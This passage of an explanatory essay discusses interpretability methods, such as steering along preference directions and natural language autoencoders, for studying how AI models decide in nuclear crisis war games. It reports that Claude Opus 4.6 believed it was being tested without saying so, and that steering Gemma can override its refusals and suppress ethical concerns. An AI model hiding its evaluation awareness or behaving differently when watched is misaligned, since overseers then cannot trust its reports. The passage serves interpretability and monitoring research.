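Steering shows that a direction can change a choice, but not whether it normally does. To find out, researchers would also need to remove the direction and see whether the choices became less consistent. That test could still miss a real preference, because Gilg and colleagues found several independent directions that track preferences, and the others might compensate when one is removed.

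A direction's meaning may also change during a long game. Gilg and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and colleagues showing that features that seem to represent something stable, such as whether a statement is factual, can reorganise during a conversation to suit the role a model is playing. A direction that measures dislike of nuclear war on turn 1 might measure something else after the model has played Premier Beta for twenty turns.

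With those precautions, internal measurement could help explain the deadline shift. Researchers could have an open model play the same crisis with and without a final turn, and measure its evaluation of nuclear use separately from its estimate of the likelihood of defeat. If only the estimate rose as the deadline approached, the shift would fit a fixed preference. If the evaluation of nuclear use became more favourable, the preference would have changed with the situation. Measuring the two separately would be difficult, but the model's choices alone can't distinguish these explanations.

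### How far the measurements reach

Steering worked in Gemma but not in the larger Qwen model, where the direction predicted preferences well but steering along it produced no comparable change. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's different architecture might be responsible, or that smaller models represent the preferences of different characters in a shared space while larger ones keep them separate. When they compared Qwen's Assistant with a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, a direction from either one barely predicted the other's preferences. The sharing they found may therefore be limited to characters created by a prompt, or to particular models.

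Steering with the direction that controls task choice can also override Gemma's refusals of harmful requests and stop it from raising ethical concerns. If the same intervention made a model launch a nuclear strike, it might have done so by weakening a general reluctance to do harm, without making the model value victory more.

The models in Payne's games are closed, so only their developers can take these measurements directly. Anthropic has a method that could be particularly useful for Claude Opus 4.6, which refused to launch in the later nuclear game even when a launch would have guaranteed a win. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe this method. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A more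 accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activation.

They used the method to examine Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method's training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their findings with other methods. Applying the same tools to the nuclear game could show whether Opus held back while representing the exercise as a test of its character, which might never appear in its written reasoning.

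A full account of how a large model reaches its decisions is much further off. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to practical problems. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one influence on the change in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

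Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey announced in December 2026. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 18 months, including monitors that inspect internal activity. Anthropic already runs some of these monitors on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
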